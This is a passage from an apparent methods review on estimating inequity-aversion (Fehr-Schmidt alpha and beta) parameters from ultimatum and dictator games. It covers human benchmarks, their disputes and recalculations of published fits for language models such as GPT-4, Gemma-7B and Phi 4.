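As with responders, this is a straight line. The point where it crosses zero gives beta, and the slope gives mu. The four players in the table above would now behave differently. Given a choice between (20, 0) and 15 each, player A would choose the equal split almost every time, player B 73% of the time, player C 18% and player D 12%.

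Blanco and colleagues considered other lists and showed why they cover less of the range. If the equal option stays at 10 pounds each and the unequal one gives the subject 20 pounds and the other person between 0 and 10, every subject with a beta below 0.5 always chooses the unequal option. If the unequal option instead gives the other person nothing and the subject increasing amounts, the list can detect low betas but needs very large payoffs to detect high ones, such as 100 pounds for a beta of 0.9.

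Multiplying gifts is another way to vary the price. In *Uncovering the fairness of AI*, Dodivers and Rafai added a multiplier to a dictator game for ChatGPT. An earlier study had found that ChatGPT gave away half its money in the standard version. If the recipient gets m dollars for each dollar given, a gift of one dollar narrows the gap by 1 + m dollars. In the Fehr-Schmidt model, giving that dollar is worthwhile when beta is above 1 / (1 + m). This threshold is 0.25 with a multiplier of 3 and 0.67 with a multiplier of one half.

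Multipliers also help distinguish a preference for equality from a habit of giving half. With 10 dollars and a multiplier of 3, giving 2.50 dollars leaves both players with 7.50. Giving half leaves the divider with 5 dollars and the recipient with 15. No one with a positive alpha or beta would choose that split over the equal one.

Varying the total has a cost, because some people care about the total itself. An equal split of 15 pounds each produces 30 pounds altogether, 10 more than the unequal option. Blanco and colleagues show that adding a weight gamma on the sum of both payoffs changes the measured guilt parameter to

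(beta + gamma) / (1 + 2 × gamma)

A subject with no guilt and a gamma of 0.25 would thus have a measured beta of 0.17. Concern for the total also lowers the measured alpha, because it makes a subject less willing to destroy money by rejecting an offer. In two-player games the adjusted alpha and beta predict the same choices as the three original parameters, so Blanco and colleagues see no need to estimate gamma separately. That is reasonable for predicting choices, but it makes beta harder to interpret as a dislike of inequality, since generosity towards the other player can produce the same number.

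### Asking proposers what they expect

Researchers who want to use ultimatum offers can instead ask proposers how they expect responders to react. The review by Capraro and colleagues cites studies in which proposers typically offered more than they thought responders would require, which suggests that fear of rejection is not their only motive. But a proposer who is unsure what responders will accept might offer extra for purely selfish reasons, so it helps to ask how likely they think each offer is to be accepted.

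Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest (2008), in *Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population using Experimental Decisions*, collected these probabilities from a sample of the Dutch population. Proposers chose one of eight ways to divide 10 euros. None was an equal split, so they had to offer either more or less than half. They then estimated how many people out of 100 would accept each of the eight offers. This question came second so that it could not influence the offer, and proposers earned nothing for accurate answers.

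The estimation multiplies each proposer's believed chance of acceptance by the utility of the accepted split, then adds noise. Including these beliefs can make an offer informative about guilt. Suppose two proposers each offer half of 10 dollars. The first thinks 40 out of 100 people would accept 4 dollars, so the equal offer isn't evidence of guilt, because even a selfish person would prefer it to offering 4. The second thinks 95 out of 100 would accept 4 dollars. Offering 4 then has an expected utility of 0.95 × (6 − 2 × beta), which is below the 5 from an equal split only if beta is above 0.37, so this proposer's equal offer is evidence of guilt.

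Once researchers know the beliefs, the possibility of rejection even helps them to separate beta from noise. Write q for the believed chance that the responder accepts a share s. Expected utility divided by mu is

[(1 − beta) / mu] × q + [(2 × beta − 1) / mu] × q × s

If q differs enough between offers, we can infer both quantities in square brackets from the choices, and their ratio gives beta whatever the value of mu. If q is the same for every offer, the first term no longer affects the choice, and we have the same difficulty as with fixed-sum dictator games.

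The method depends on proposers stating probabilities close to the ones that guided their offers. Bellemare and colleagues found that proposers' answers implied lower acceptance rates when asked how many people would accept an offer than when asked how many would reject it. The difference was smallest near an equal split. To correct for the effect of wording, the estimation assumes that the two wordings bias the answers by equal amounts in opposite directions, so the true belief lies between them.

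Beliefs may also be related to preferences, since proposers who were more optimistic about acceptance tended to be less averse to being behind. Assuming that the two are independent could lead researchers to attribute the effect of one to the other, so Bellemare and colleagues estimate them together.

Researchers can ask a language model the same question, but they have to decide where to ask it. If they ask after the offer in the same conversation, the model may give probabilities that fit the offer it has just made. If they ask before the offer, the question may change the offer. Asking in a separate conversation avoids both problems, but the stated probabilities may then differ from whatever expectations shaped the original offer.

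## Estimates for human subjects and the dispute over them

To judge whether a language model's alpha of 0.5 is high or low, a researcher needs human values for comparison. Economists have published many since 1999. The best-known ones are not estimates in the usual sense, and the later ones vary with the game people played and the method researchers used to estimate parameters from the players' choices.

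### The values Fehr and Schmidt chose

Fehr and Schmidt wanted to know whether a single mix of people could explain behaviour in several kinds of experiment. They built the mix from published ultimatum games. For responders, they assumed the four groups described in the previous section, whose alphas are 0, 0.5, 1 and 4. For proposers, they noted that roughly 40% of people offer an equal split, 30% offer between 40% of the sum and half, and 30% offer less than 40%. These offers correspond to the three ranges of beta in the previous section, with boundaries at 0.235 and 0.5. Fehr and Schmidt picked one value from each range:

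| Share of people | Alpha | Acceptance threshold (% of the sum) | Beta | Best offer (% of the sum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33 |
| 30% | 0.5 | 25 | 0.25 | 44 |
| 30% | 1 | 33 | 0.6 | 50 |
| 10% | 4 | 44 | 0.6 | 50 |

The averages are 0.85 for alpha and 0.315 for beta, but both depend heavily on values that the data don't determine. The most envious 10% contribute 0.4 to the average alpha, nearly half of it. Fehr and Schmidt included this group because some people in every experiment reject offers very close to an equal split. If this group rejected offers below 47.5% of the sum instead of 44%, its alpha would be 9.5 and the average would rise to 1.40. For beta, choosing other values within the same three ranges could give an average anywhere from 0.27 to 0.62.

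The shares of responders are round numbers too. Fehr and Schmidt describe the 10% as a conservative assumption and introduce one of the 30% groups with the words "say, 30 percent". The table also pairs high alphas with high betas. This pairing is an assumption as well because, as Blanco and colleagues point out, earlier researchers had not collected the data needed to measure both parameters in the same people.

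Fehr and Schmidt then tried the mix on other games. In one, several responders compete for a single offer, and one responder with an alpha of zero is enough to make the others accept an offer of zero. The mix implies that 83% of groups of five contain at least one such responder. In the experiment, 71% of responders were willing to accept zero by the last round.

Fehr and Schmidt also looked at public-good games, in which group members decide how much to pay into a common pot that benefits everyone. Their mix of preferences predicts that almost nobody contributes in the final round, and in experiments 73% of people contributed nothing in that round. When members can pay to punish each other, the mix predicts that the conditions for full cooperation hold in 61% of groups of four, and in experiments about 80% of people cooperated fully. Fehr and Schmidt called this comparison "rather crude"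 and suggested a stricter test, in which the same people would play several games.

### Chosen or estimated?

Binmore and Shaked (2010), in *Experimental economics*, called for stricter standards, using the research on inequity aversion as a case study. They objected that Fehr and Schmidt had presented a convenient set of parameters as if the ultimatum data had determined it.

In three later papers on contracts, where one player pays another for effort, Fehr, Schmidt and their co-authors assumed that 60% of people are selfish and that the other 40% have an alpha of 2 and a beta of 0.6. Binmore and Shaked also objected that Fehr and Schmidt "feel free to change the parameters of their model", a charge that Fehr and Schmidt quote in their reply, *On Inequity Aversion* (2009). Binmore and Shaked argued that even the new values did not fit the data. If 60% of people are selfish, about 60% of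 the choices at each stage of the game should maximise money, but the actual proportions were different.

Shaked (2006), in *On the Explanatory Value of Inequity Aversion Theory*, had already objected more broadly that the theory has an unlimited number of parameters and, depending on their values, can predict anything from ruthless competition to full cooperation. A good fit is therefore weak evidence for the theory unless something other than the fit determines the parameters.

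Fehr and Schmidt replied that they had never claimed to estimate anything. In the 1999 paper, they say they chose the distribution because it was consistent with the ultimatum evidence, and they agree that many others would have been too. They changed the values for the contract games to make the mathematics manageable. Those games have several stages and players don't know each other's type, so even with two types of player, each paper needed an appendix of 10 to 20 pages. They add that they used the same two types in all three papers, although fitting each game separately would have been easier.

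Fehr and Schmidt also defend the model as a guide to averages. In one of the contract experiments, it predicted an average effort of 5.4, and the actual average was 5.2. It was less accurate for the voluntary bonuses that employers could pay afterwards, predicting an average of 6.2 when the actual average was 10.4. Fehr and Schmidt concede that individual behaviour was noisy and that some employers paid a bonus for a given level of effort on one occasion and none on another.

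The simplification barely changes the average alpha, which is 0.80 in the contract papers, but it greatly changes the predictions for the ultimatum game. Under the new mix, 60% of responders would accept an offer of 10% of the sum, compared with 30% under the 1999 mix. At an offer of 35%, the new mix still predicts 60% acceptance, while the old one predicts 90%. So Binmore and Shaked were right that these parameters did not carry over between games, even if the reason for changing them was convenience.

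Eckel and Gintis (2009), in *Blaming the Messenger*, also defended Fehr and Schmidt and called the critique "deeply flawed". Binmore and Shaked answered that neither reply disputed any of their factual claims. The two sides disagree about whether the 1999 exercise was good science, but neither regards its values as estimates. The alpha of 0.85 was not estimated from a sample and has no margin of error, so it is a poor human average to compare with a language model's alpha.

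### The same people in four games

Blanco and colleagues ran the kind of test that Fehr and Schmidt had suggested. In 2005, their subjects at Royal Holloway, University of London, played four games without learning any results until the end. One game, drawn at random, determined their pay. The researchers checked whether each subject's alpha from the ultimatum game and beta from the modified dictator game predicted that subject's other decisions.

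For the 61 people with usable answers, the alphas resembled the distribution Fehr and Schmidt assumed in 1999. For example, 13% had an alpha of at least 4.5, compared with the assumed 10%. The betas were higher than assumed, with 56% of people above 0.5 instead of 40%.

The data did not support the pairing of high alphas with high betas. The correlation between the two was −0.03, indistinguishable from zero, and 23 of the 61 people had a beta greater than their alpha, which the Fehr-Schmidt model rules out. A language model that appears to have a higher beta (guilt) than alpha (envy) is therefore not unusual by human standards.

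Besides the two games that measure the parameters, the subjects played a public-good game and a prisoner's dilemma. In the public-good game, two people started with 10 pounds each, and every pound either contributed paid 70 pence to each of them. In the prisoner's dilemma, one player chose to cooperate or defect, and the other then responded. They received 14 pounds each if both cooperated and 10 pounds each if both defected. If only one defected, that player received 17 pounds and the other received 7.

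A second mover who has seen the first player cooperate can take 14 pounds by cooperating too, or 17 pounds with a lead of 10 by defecting. The utilities are 14 and 17 − 10 × beta, so people with a beta above 0.3 should cooperate. The same reasoning gives a cut-off for each of the other decisions:

| Decision | Who should take it | Number predicted | Number who did | Of those predicted | Of the others |
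|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer half in the ultimatum game | Beta above 0.5 | 33 | 29 | 18 of 33 | 11 of 26 |
| Contribute nothing to the public good | Beta below 0.3 | 20 | 17 | 7 of 20 | 10 of 41 |
| Cooperate as first mover | Alpha below 0.52 | 30 | 21 | 10 of 30 | 11 of 31 |
| Cooperate after the other has cooperated | Beta above 0.3 | 41 | 23 | 19 of 41 | 4 of 20 |

(The first row leaves out two people who offered more than half. The cut-off for first movers assumes that they know how guilt varies among the other players.)

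In the first three rows, the predicted totals are close enough to the actual ones that Blanco and colleagues could not reject the model. But a person's alpha or beta hardly helps to predict what that person did. Among people the model predicted would offer half regardless of their beliefs about responders, only 55% did so, compared with 42% of the rest. Most of the people predicted to contribute nothing contributed something. With 61 subjects, the tests could have missed a modest relationship but would have revealed a strong one.

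In the last row, by contrast, far fewer people cooperated than the model predicted, but those with a beta above 0.3 were more than twice as likely to cooperate as those below it. The correlation between beta and cooperation was 0.34.

Subjects' choices were correlated across these games. Second movers who cooperated also tended to contribute more to the public good and make higher ultimatum offers, with correlations of 0.41 and 0.49 respectively. About a third of the subjects were consistently cooperative or consistently uncooperative in all of these decisions. Subjects with higher acceptance thresholds also tended to make higher ultimatum offers. Blanco and colleagues suggest that people who would reject a low offer expect others to reject it too.

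Blanco and colleagues attribute the poor individual predictions to different motives dominating in different games. Rejecting a low offer hurts the person who made it, so the measured alpha may include a wish to retaliate. In the modified dictator game, the other player has done nothing to reward or punish. Blanco and colleagues think a full account might need one beta for situations like this and another for those in which people respond to each other's actions. If so, a beta estimated from a list of dictator choices is not a general measure of concern for others, even for the person who made the choices.

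### Averages across studies

*Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) combines 289 estimates from 40 articles. Its averages give more weight to precise estimates and account for some studies contributing several. The average alpha is 0.467, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 0.302 and 0.642. The average beta is 0.331, with a 95% range of 0.266 to 0.396.

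These ranges describe the uncertainty about the average, and the spread between studies is much wider. About 40% of the estimated alphas are zero or negative, and the median is only 0.12. Alpha is greater than beta in 57 of the studies' 140 pairs of estimates. Nunnari and Pozzi found no compelling evidence that researchers had held back unwelcome results. Still, when they corrected for possible publication bias, alpha fell to 0.340 and beta rose to 0.400, so which parameter is larger depends on the correction.

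The estimates vary partly because the tasks and subjects differ. Estimates of alpha are higher, and estimates of beta lower, when people play against someone who also makes decisions than when they simply choose between payoffs for themselves and another person. People in France, Italy, Spain and Turkey also had higher betas than people in the United States and northern Europe.

Different estimation methods can give different results even for the same experiment. Blanco and colleagues' individual estimates average 1.18 for alpha and 0.47 for beta, according to Nunnari and Pozzi. When Blanco and colleagues instead fitted one alpha, one beta and one error parameter to everyone's decisions in all four games, they got an alpha of 0.91 (standard error 0.26) and a beta of 0.38 (standard error 0.12). The error parameter was 13.16 pounds, which means the fitted player would choose an option worth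 5 pounds more to them only 59% of the time, although some of this apparent error may be differences between people.

The average of 1.18 also depends on the minimum alpha of 4.5 recorded for the eight people who rejected everything below an equal split. Applying the midpoint rule to them, as to the other subjects, would give them an alpha of 9.5 and raise the average to about 1.84, even though everyone's choices would be the same.

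The table compares the available averages and converts each alpha into the acceptance threshold of a responder with that alpha. The figures for Goeree and Holt come from the comparison by Blanco and colleagues.

| Source | Task | Alpha | Beta | Threshold for this alpha (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fehr and Schmidt, chosen values | Earlier ultimatum games | 0.85 | 0.315 | 31 |
| Blanco and colleagues, average of individuals | Ultimatum responses for alpha, modified dictator game for beta | 1.18 | 0.47 | 35 |
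| Blanco and colleagues, single fit | All four games | 0.91 | 0.38 | 32 |
| Goeree and Holt, single fit | Seven two-round bargaining games | 0.86 | 0.66 for proposers, 0.12 for responders | 32 |
| Nunnari and Pozzi, weighted average | Mixed tasks from 40 articles | 0.467 | 0.331 | 24 |
| Nunnari and Pozzi, unweighted median | Mixed tasks from 40 articles | 0.12 | 0.26 | 10 |

Some studies don't fit such a table because they use a different formula. Bellemare and colleagues, whose Dutch survey also collected proposers' beliefs, added the square of each payoff gap to the utility function. According to Nunnari and Pozzi, they found that guilt grows almost in proportion to how far ahead a person is, while each extra euro of disadvantage hurts less than the one before. A person then has no single alpha. An alpha fitted to offers just below half would be higher than one fitted to very low offers,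 so two studies of the same people could disagree only because they used different offers.

van Leeuwen and Alger (2024), in *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, added another motive. A person with this Kantian concern, named after the philosopher Immanuel Kant, judges an action partly by what would happen if everyone acted the same way. In a laboratory experiment on social dilemmas, van Leeuwen and Alger found that two or three types described their subjects well, and all of them had such a concern. In a 2021 draft, van Leeuwen and Alger described two types, one of which combined it with inequity aversion and the other with spite.

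Leaving this motive out can distort the estimate of beta. In the public-good game that Blanco and colleagues used, each player ends up with 14 pounds if both contribute everything and 10 pounds if both contribute nothing. Someone who asks what would happen if both did the same has a reason to contribute even if they feel no guilt about being ahead. But the Fehr-Schmidt model can explain their contribution only with a beta of at least 0.3.

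There is thus no single human benchmark for a language model. A model with a beta of 0.3 would seem less averse to being ahead than the people in the modified dictator game, and much more averse than the responders in Goeree and Holt's fit. The result can also reverse depending on whether average acceptance thresholds or average alphas are compared. In the 1999 mix, the average threshold is 22% of the sum and the average alpha is 0.85. A language model that accepts offers from 25% upwards has an alpha of 0.5, so its threshold is above the average for the mix even though its alpha is below it.

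A fair comparison gives the model the same task as the people, with the same sums, possible choices and instructions. The instructions matter because wording alone changed what people chose in experiments reviewed by Capraro and colleagues. Researchers should apply one estimation method to both sets of answers, including the same rule for players who accept or reject everything. Where the individual human data are available, they can also report where the model falls in the distribution. A model with an alpha of 0.5 would be below the 1999 mix's average of 0.85 but at its median.

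## Two sets of estimates for language models, recalculated

Ross and colleagues published the first prominent fit of the Fehr-Schmidt model to language models in 2024. A year later, Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni fitted it to one more model in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*. Both papers report a higher beta (more guilt) and a lower alpha (less envy) in the language models than in people. They estimate alpha from responders' decisions, which can at least place limits on it, but they calculate beta with a formula for a different game. The recalculations below use only published figures and appear in neither paper.

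### A formula from another task

Ross and colleagues used sums of 2 to 10 dollars, and newer models have since superseded all six that they analysed. For beta, their appendix uses

beta = 1 − average share offered

and cites Blanco and colleagues. But in that study the formula was 1 − x / 20, and x was not an offer. It was the equal payment at which a subject in the modified dictator game was indifferent between x pounds for each player and 20 pounds for themselves alone. A low x meant that the subject would give up a lot of money for equality, so it correctly produced a high beta. A low offer in the ultimatum game means that the proposer is trying to keep most of the money, and the formula still produces a high beta.

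| Model | Average offer (% of the sum) | Typical spread of repeated offers (percentage points) | Beta from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62 | 21 | 0.38 |
| Llama 2 13B | 56 | 6 | 0.44 |
| Gemini Pro | 51 | 17 | 0.49 |
| Claude 2.1 | 50 | 4 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 47 | 2 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 | 46 | 2 | 0.54 |

The most generous language model gets the lowest guilt parameter (beta), and the least generous gets the highest. A proposer who offered nothing would get a beta of 1, and one who offered everything would get a beta of 0. A beta of 1 is the point at which a player in the Fehr-Schmidt model is willing to throw money away to reduce their lead.

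Suppose a nearly selfish player offers 5% of the sum and would accept as little as 1%. The formula gives this player a beta of 0.95, and the acceptance threshold gives an alpha of about 0.01. By this method, a player close to the selfish prediction would clearly seem to feel more guilt and less envy than humans.

The comparison with people has the same problem. Ross and colleagues took their human benchmark from Fehr and Schmidt's 1999 paper, where the average beta is 0.315. People typically offer 40 to 50% of the sum, which the formula would convert into a beta of 0.5 to 0.6, so they too would appear to feel much more guilt than the benchmark.

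*Examining LLMs in Economic Settings* (Ross, 2024), a thesis on the same research, summarises the result as "stronger inequity aversion" than in human subjects. That summary depends on the betas, because a lower alpha alone would mean weaker inequity aversion.

### What the offers do support

Without the formula, we can infer much less about guilt from the offers, since a proposer who offers half may have any beta. An offer below half normally means that beta is no higher than 0.5, but not when the proposer can only offer whole dollars and the sum is odd. With 9 dollars to divide, the most equal offers are 4 and 5, and a proposer who expects the responder to accept either will offer 4 for any beta below 1.

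This matters for GPT-4 because four of the nine sums from 2 to 10 dollars are odd. A proposer who always offered half, rounded down to a whole dollar, would offer 45.6% on average. GPT-4's average was 46%. Rounding could therefore explain the shortfall from an equal split, which the formula converts into extra guilt. The match doesn't prove that GPT-4 followed this rule, which would produce a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points across sums. Ross and colleagues report a variation of only 1%. But no proposer making whole-dollar offers close to half of these sums could be that consistent, so the reported figure may measure something else.

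GPT-3.5 Turbo's average of 62% is harder to interpret because its offers varied so much. A proposer who offered half the sum three times out of four and all of it the fourth time would average 62.5%, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. Those figures almost match the model's, but none of the proposer's offers would be near 62%. The model's average could reflect either equal splits mixed with misunderstandings or a genuine tendency to offer more than half. We need the distribution of offers to tell which.

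Even a model that reliably offers half may not dislike inequality. From their dictator game with multiplied gifts, Dodivers and Rafaï concluded that ChatGPT-3.5 treated half as a focal point, an obvious number to choose, and that its donations did not express fairness. If the proposers in the table did the same, that would explain many of their near-equal offers without any guilt.

### Gemma-7B

Corazzini and colleagues tested only one model, Google's Gemma-7B, in the ultimatum game and used another for a gambling task. They report an acceptance threshold close to 1 dollar, an alpha of 0.454 and a beta of 0.542.

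They estimated beta from the average offer and describe a larger beta as a greater willingness "to offer substantial amounts", but the value they report for Gemma-7B, 0.542, suggests the opposite. If they used the same formula as Ross and colleagues, this beta corresponds to an average offer of 45.8%, just below the 46 to 48% they report for prompts specifying the players' gender. If beta were simply the share offered, Gemma-7B would have had to offer 54%. Under the formula that fits, a less generous model would have a higher beta. A proposer who always offered half, rounded down to a whole dollar, would have a beta of 0.544, almost exactly the reported value.

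Gemma-7B's estimated alpha of 0.454 is inconsistent with accepting every positive offer, which is how Corazzini and colleagues interpret its threshold. In the Fehr-Schmidt model, a responder with this alpha rejects any offer below about 24% of the sum. It would turn down 1 dollar from any sum of 5 dollars or more, and 2 dollars from a sum of 9 or 10. If Gemma-7B does accept every positive offer, its decisions on the 10-dollar sum limit alpha only to between 0 and 0.125, so a responder with no envy would make the same choices.

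The higher estimate is partly due to offers being in whole dollars. A threshold of exactly 1 dollar at every sum from 3 to 10 dollars gives an average alpha of 0.34. This is still below 0.454, so Gemma-7B may have rejected 1 dollar at some sums. It seems to have done so in the gendered prompts, where its average thresholds were around 1.5 dollars. The data might then support a small positive alpha for some sums, but not a single value of 0.454 if the model accepted every offer.

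For the gendered prompts, Corazzini and colleagues told the model to play as Joseph (he/him) or Kelly (she/her). The differences were small:

- Average offers stayed between 46 and 48% for every pairing. On a sum of 10 dollars, this is a difference of at most 20 cents.
- Repeated offers varied slightly more when the responder was female, with a spread of 7.7 percentage points compared with 6.0 for male responders.
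- The average acceptance threshold was 1.52 dollars for male responders and 1.46 for female ones.

The last difference could come from a single threshold. Each gender of responder has 18 thresholds, one for each combination of nine sums and two proposer genders. If one threshold moved by a dollar, a simple average would change by 0.056 dollars, about the size of the reported gap.

Female proposers had a slightly higher beta than male proposers, which Corazzini and colleagues interpret as a more "other-regarding" orientation. But if beta is 1 minus the average offer, female proposers offered slightly less, and the interpretation should be reversed.

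### Do language models reverse the human order?

Corazzini and colleagues argue that people generally have an alpha greater than their beta and that language models show the opposite. The results of Ross and colleagues also suggest this. But the method makes this result likely regardless of the models' preferences. When the average offer is half or less, the formula always gives a beta of at least 0.5. Alpha exceeds 0.5 only if the responder rejects an offer of a quarter of the sum. Any model that offers no more than half and accepts a quarter will therefore appear to have a beta greater than its alpha.

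A model's choices often don't show whether its envy (alpha) or its guilt (beta) is greater. For example, a model might offer half of 10 dollars as proposer and accept every positive offer as responder. An alpha of 0.1 and a beta of 0 fit these choices if the proposer expects the responder to reject lower offers. An alpha of 0 and a beta of 0.6 also fit them, whatever the proposer expects.

The supposed human order is also uncertain, as the estimates from Blanco and colleagues and from Nunnari and Pozzi showed. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) provides even clearer evidence: 68% of the people making choices had a beta greater than their alpha, and the averages were 0.26 for beta and 0.02 for alpha. The study's utility function also includes altruism, so these values are not directly comparable with those from the two-parameter model. Still, they show that a higher beta than alpha would not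 distinguish language models from people.

The claim that models have less envy than people is better supported. Most of the models that Ross and colleagues tested accepted lower offers than people do, and the researchers' formula gives the highest alpha consistent with each threshold. The true alphas could be lower, which would strengthen the claim for those models. Llama 2 13B was an exception because it rejected every offer.

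Newer tests make it hard to extend the claim to language models in general. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), Gemma-2 rejected almost every offer in the standard game, although Gemma-7B, from the same family, had accepted almost all positive offers. R1-Distill rejected offers of 10 to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepted offers of 40 and above. On a sum of 100, its alpha would be between 1.4 and 2, well above the average of 0.85 in Fehr and Schmidt's mix. The paper warns against drawing conclusions about language models as a class from any single model.

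Some models also readily punish unfairness when they are not the victims. *Outraged AI* (2025) let models pay to punish someone else's division of money. GPT-3.5's odds of punishing were about 35 times those of people, and o3-mini's were about 12 times. The models' punishment rose sharply between a 15/15 split and a 16/14 split, then stayed high as the split became more unequal. People increased their punishment more gradually and were more sensitive to its cost. This game does not measure alpha, because the punisher isn't the player who receives the smaller share, but the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that language models are generally reluctant to punish unfair divisions.

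### How far the prompt checks go

Ross and colleagues tested whether their results depended on the answer format by changing the fields that a model had to fill in. Only GPT-3.5 Turbo significantly changed its strategy, as a proposer in the ultimatum game. This result and their test at a temperature of zero make it less likely that a minor formatting choice or random sampling produced the offers. But neither check can validate the formula for beta, which gives 0.54 whenever GPT-4 offers 46%, regardless of the format.

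In other games, Ross and colleagues also changed the order and labels of the options, but they could not do this for the ultimatum game because it did not use multiple-choice questions. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, tested a larger change in a set of behavioural games that included the ultimatum game. They replaced open answers with a list of options, which significantly changed the choices of all four of their models in about half of the games.

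The original prompts also ordered the steps differently for the two roles. A responder had to calculate both players' payoffs before deciding whether to accept, while a proposer had to state an offer before doing the calculation. Language models write their answers in order, so only the responder's decision could draw on the written calculation. Any comparison between an alpha from one prompt and a beta from the other includes this difference in order.

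The models may also have been repeating familiar results. Ross and colleagues reworded the original human studies and tested the models' arithmetic partly to guard against this, but they acknowledge that they cannot rule out memorisation. A model that has learned from its training text that proposers usually offer nearly half could reproduce that figure without weighing either player's payoff.

### Newer data and a different fit

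Gu (2026), in *Is AI Becoming More Human?*, collected ultimatum offers of between 30% and 47% of the sum from five consumer chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The formula used by Ross and colleagues would convert these offers into betas of 0.53 to 0.70, again with the highest beta for the lowest offer. A better way to measure guilt is therefore still needed for newer models.

Cook and colleagues instead fitted alpha, beta and an error parameter to choices in a dictator game. The recipient could reject the offer, but the divider would then keep the whole sum, so rejection was no threat. Most of the models still offered close to half. Cook and colleagues found stronger inequity aversion than Ross and colleagues did, and stronger than is typical in human experiments.

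Their table gives the logarithms of the parameters and swaps the usual letters, using alpha for guilt and beta for envy. When the values are converted and the usual letters restored, eight of the nine models with estimates have a beta, the guilt parameter, above 1. Microsoft's Phi 4 has a beta of 1.48. A player with that beta would rather destroy a dollar of their own than be a dollar further ahead.

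The dictator game gave Phi 4 no opportunity to destroy money. As with any fixed-sum dictator game, the choices can determine only two combinations of the three parameters. All three rows below predict exactly the same choices for Phi 4:

| | Alpha | Beta | Error parameter (as a share of the sum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published estimates, converted | 1.82 | 1.48 | 0.31 |
| Half the error | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.16 |
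| No envy | 0 | 0.71 | 0.07 |

Something other than the choices must therefore have determined which row to report. Still, the fit is more informative about guilt than the ultimatum offers are. If alpha cannot be negative, Phi 4's beta must be at least 0.71. The same calculation gives minimum betas of 0.70 to 0.90 for six of the other models, and a beta below 0.5 for Llama 4 Maverick, which tended to keep the money. OLMo 2 fits no combination of a non-negative alpha and a beta below 1. Gemma 3 has no estimate because it always offered nothing. Cook and colleagues infer that its inequity aversion is quite low, but calculating beta as 1 minus its average offer would give it a beta of 1.

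These minimums assume that the models understood that rejection could not hurt them. One of Phi 4's explanations makes this doubtful. It justified an offer of 40% by saying that responders commonly accept offers of 40 to 50%, but acceptance affects the divider's payoff only in an ultimatum game, not in this one. If the model confused the games, even its dictator offers may partly reflect an attempt to avoid rejection, which the fit counts as guilt.

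In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts tried to separate preferences more fully from other influences on behaviour. They studied three social dilemmas, in which individual and group interests conflict, and estimated how much weight models put on their own payoff, others' payoffs, inequality and the environment. They also estimated how far ahead a model plans, how often it repeats earlier actions and how often it chooses at random.

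They then compared these estimates with preferences inferred from 15 standard tests. These preferences did not consistently predict the models' choices in the dilemmas, but a fit to one dilemma helped predict choices in the others. Blanco and colleagues had found something similar in people. A corrected beta for GPT-4 or Gemma-7B would therefore need testing on new decisions before anyone could treat it as a stable preference.

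## Stake size and the identity of the other player

An estimate of alpha or beta is most useful if it describes the player and not just one version of the game. A responder with an alpha of 0.5 should then show the same alpha whether the stake is 10 dollars or 10,000, and whether the other player is a person or a computer. The Fehr-Schmidt model makes an exact prediction about stake size.

Multiplying every payoff in the game by 1,000 also multiplies the gap between the players' payoffs by 1,000. The utility of every option grows by the same factor, so the best option doesn't change. Economists call this property scale invariance. The responder in the first example, who had an alpha of 0.5 and rejected 2 dollars out of 10, would also reject 2,000 dollars out of 10,000, because the utility of accepting changes from −1 to −1,000. Proposers should also offer the same share of any sum if they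 expect responders to treat that share the same way.

Responders probably accept smaller shares when the sum is very large. Cameron (1999), in *Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game*, discusses an example from the economist Lester Telser: someone who turns down a penny out of 10 dollars might not turn down thousands of dollars out of 10 million. The Fehr-Schmidt formula has no term for this effect. If a responder accepts smaller shares of larger sums, the change can only appear in the fit as a lower alpha. If a divider gives away smaller shares of larger sums, it can only appear as a lower beta or a change in the noise.

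The noise matters because a random-utility model is scale invariant only if the error parameter mu grows in proportion to the sum. For example, a responder with an alpha of 0.5 and a mu of 1 dollar rejects an offer of 20% of a 10-dollar sum 73% of the time and an offer of 30% of it 27% of the time. With 20 dollars, the rates are 88% and 12%. The responder rejects the 30% offer less often when the sum is larger, even though alpha is the same and the acceptance threshold is still 25%. A drop in rejections is therefore clear evidence of a lower alpha only when the rejection rate for a given share falls from above half to below half.

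### What people do when the stakes rise

Large stakes are expensive, so several researchers have run their experiments where wages are low. Cameron worked with university students in Yogyakarta, Indonesia, in 1994. Her subjects first divided 5,000 rupiah, then played again with a new partner for 5,000, 40,000 or 200,000. The largest sum was worth about 100 US dollars, three times what the average participant spent in a month.

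*Learning in High Stakes Ultimatum Games* (Slonim and Roth, 1998) used stakes of 60, 300 and 1,500 crowns in the Slovak Republic. Each subject played ten times for the same stake, with a different partner each time. *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues, 2011) used a much wider range, from 20 to 20,000 rupees, in villages in northeast India.

| Study | Lowest and highest stake | Average offer at each (% of the sum) | Rejections at each |
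|---|---|---|---|
| Cameron, second round | About 2 days' and 3 months' spending | 40 and 42 | 31% and 10% of all offers |
| Slonim and Roth | 2.5 and 62.5 hours' wages | 45 and 42 (first round) | 26% and 14% of offers below half (all rounds) |
| Andersen and colleagues | 1.6 and 1,600 hours' wages | 24 and 12 | Close to zero at the highest stake |

In the first two experiments, higher stakes hardly changed the offers. *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019) found the same after pooling 13 comparisons of ultimatum offers, all for real money. Offers were 0.02 standard deviations lower at the higher stake, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 higher to 0.14 lower. In 18 comparisons of dictator games, offers fell by 0.14 standard deviations, and they tended to fall more when the stakes differed more. But the difference between the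 two games was not statistically significant.

Scale invariance predicts that ultimatum offers will remain stable as stakes rise, but two changes that cancel out could also produce this result. At high stakes, proposers may offer less because they expect responders to be less demanding, but risk-averse proposers may also offer more because they have more to lose from a rejection. Cameron suggests that risk aversion may explain why offers don't fall, as do Larney and colleagues. As before, a fit would count the extra caution as guilt or noise.

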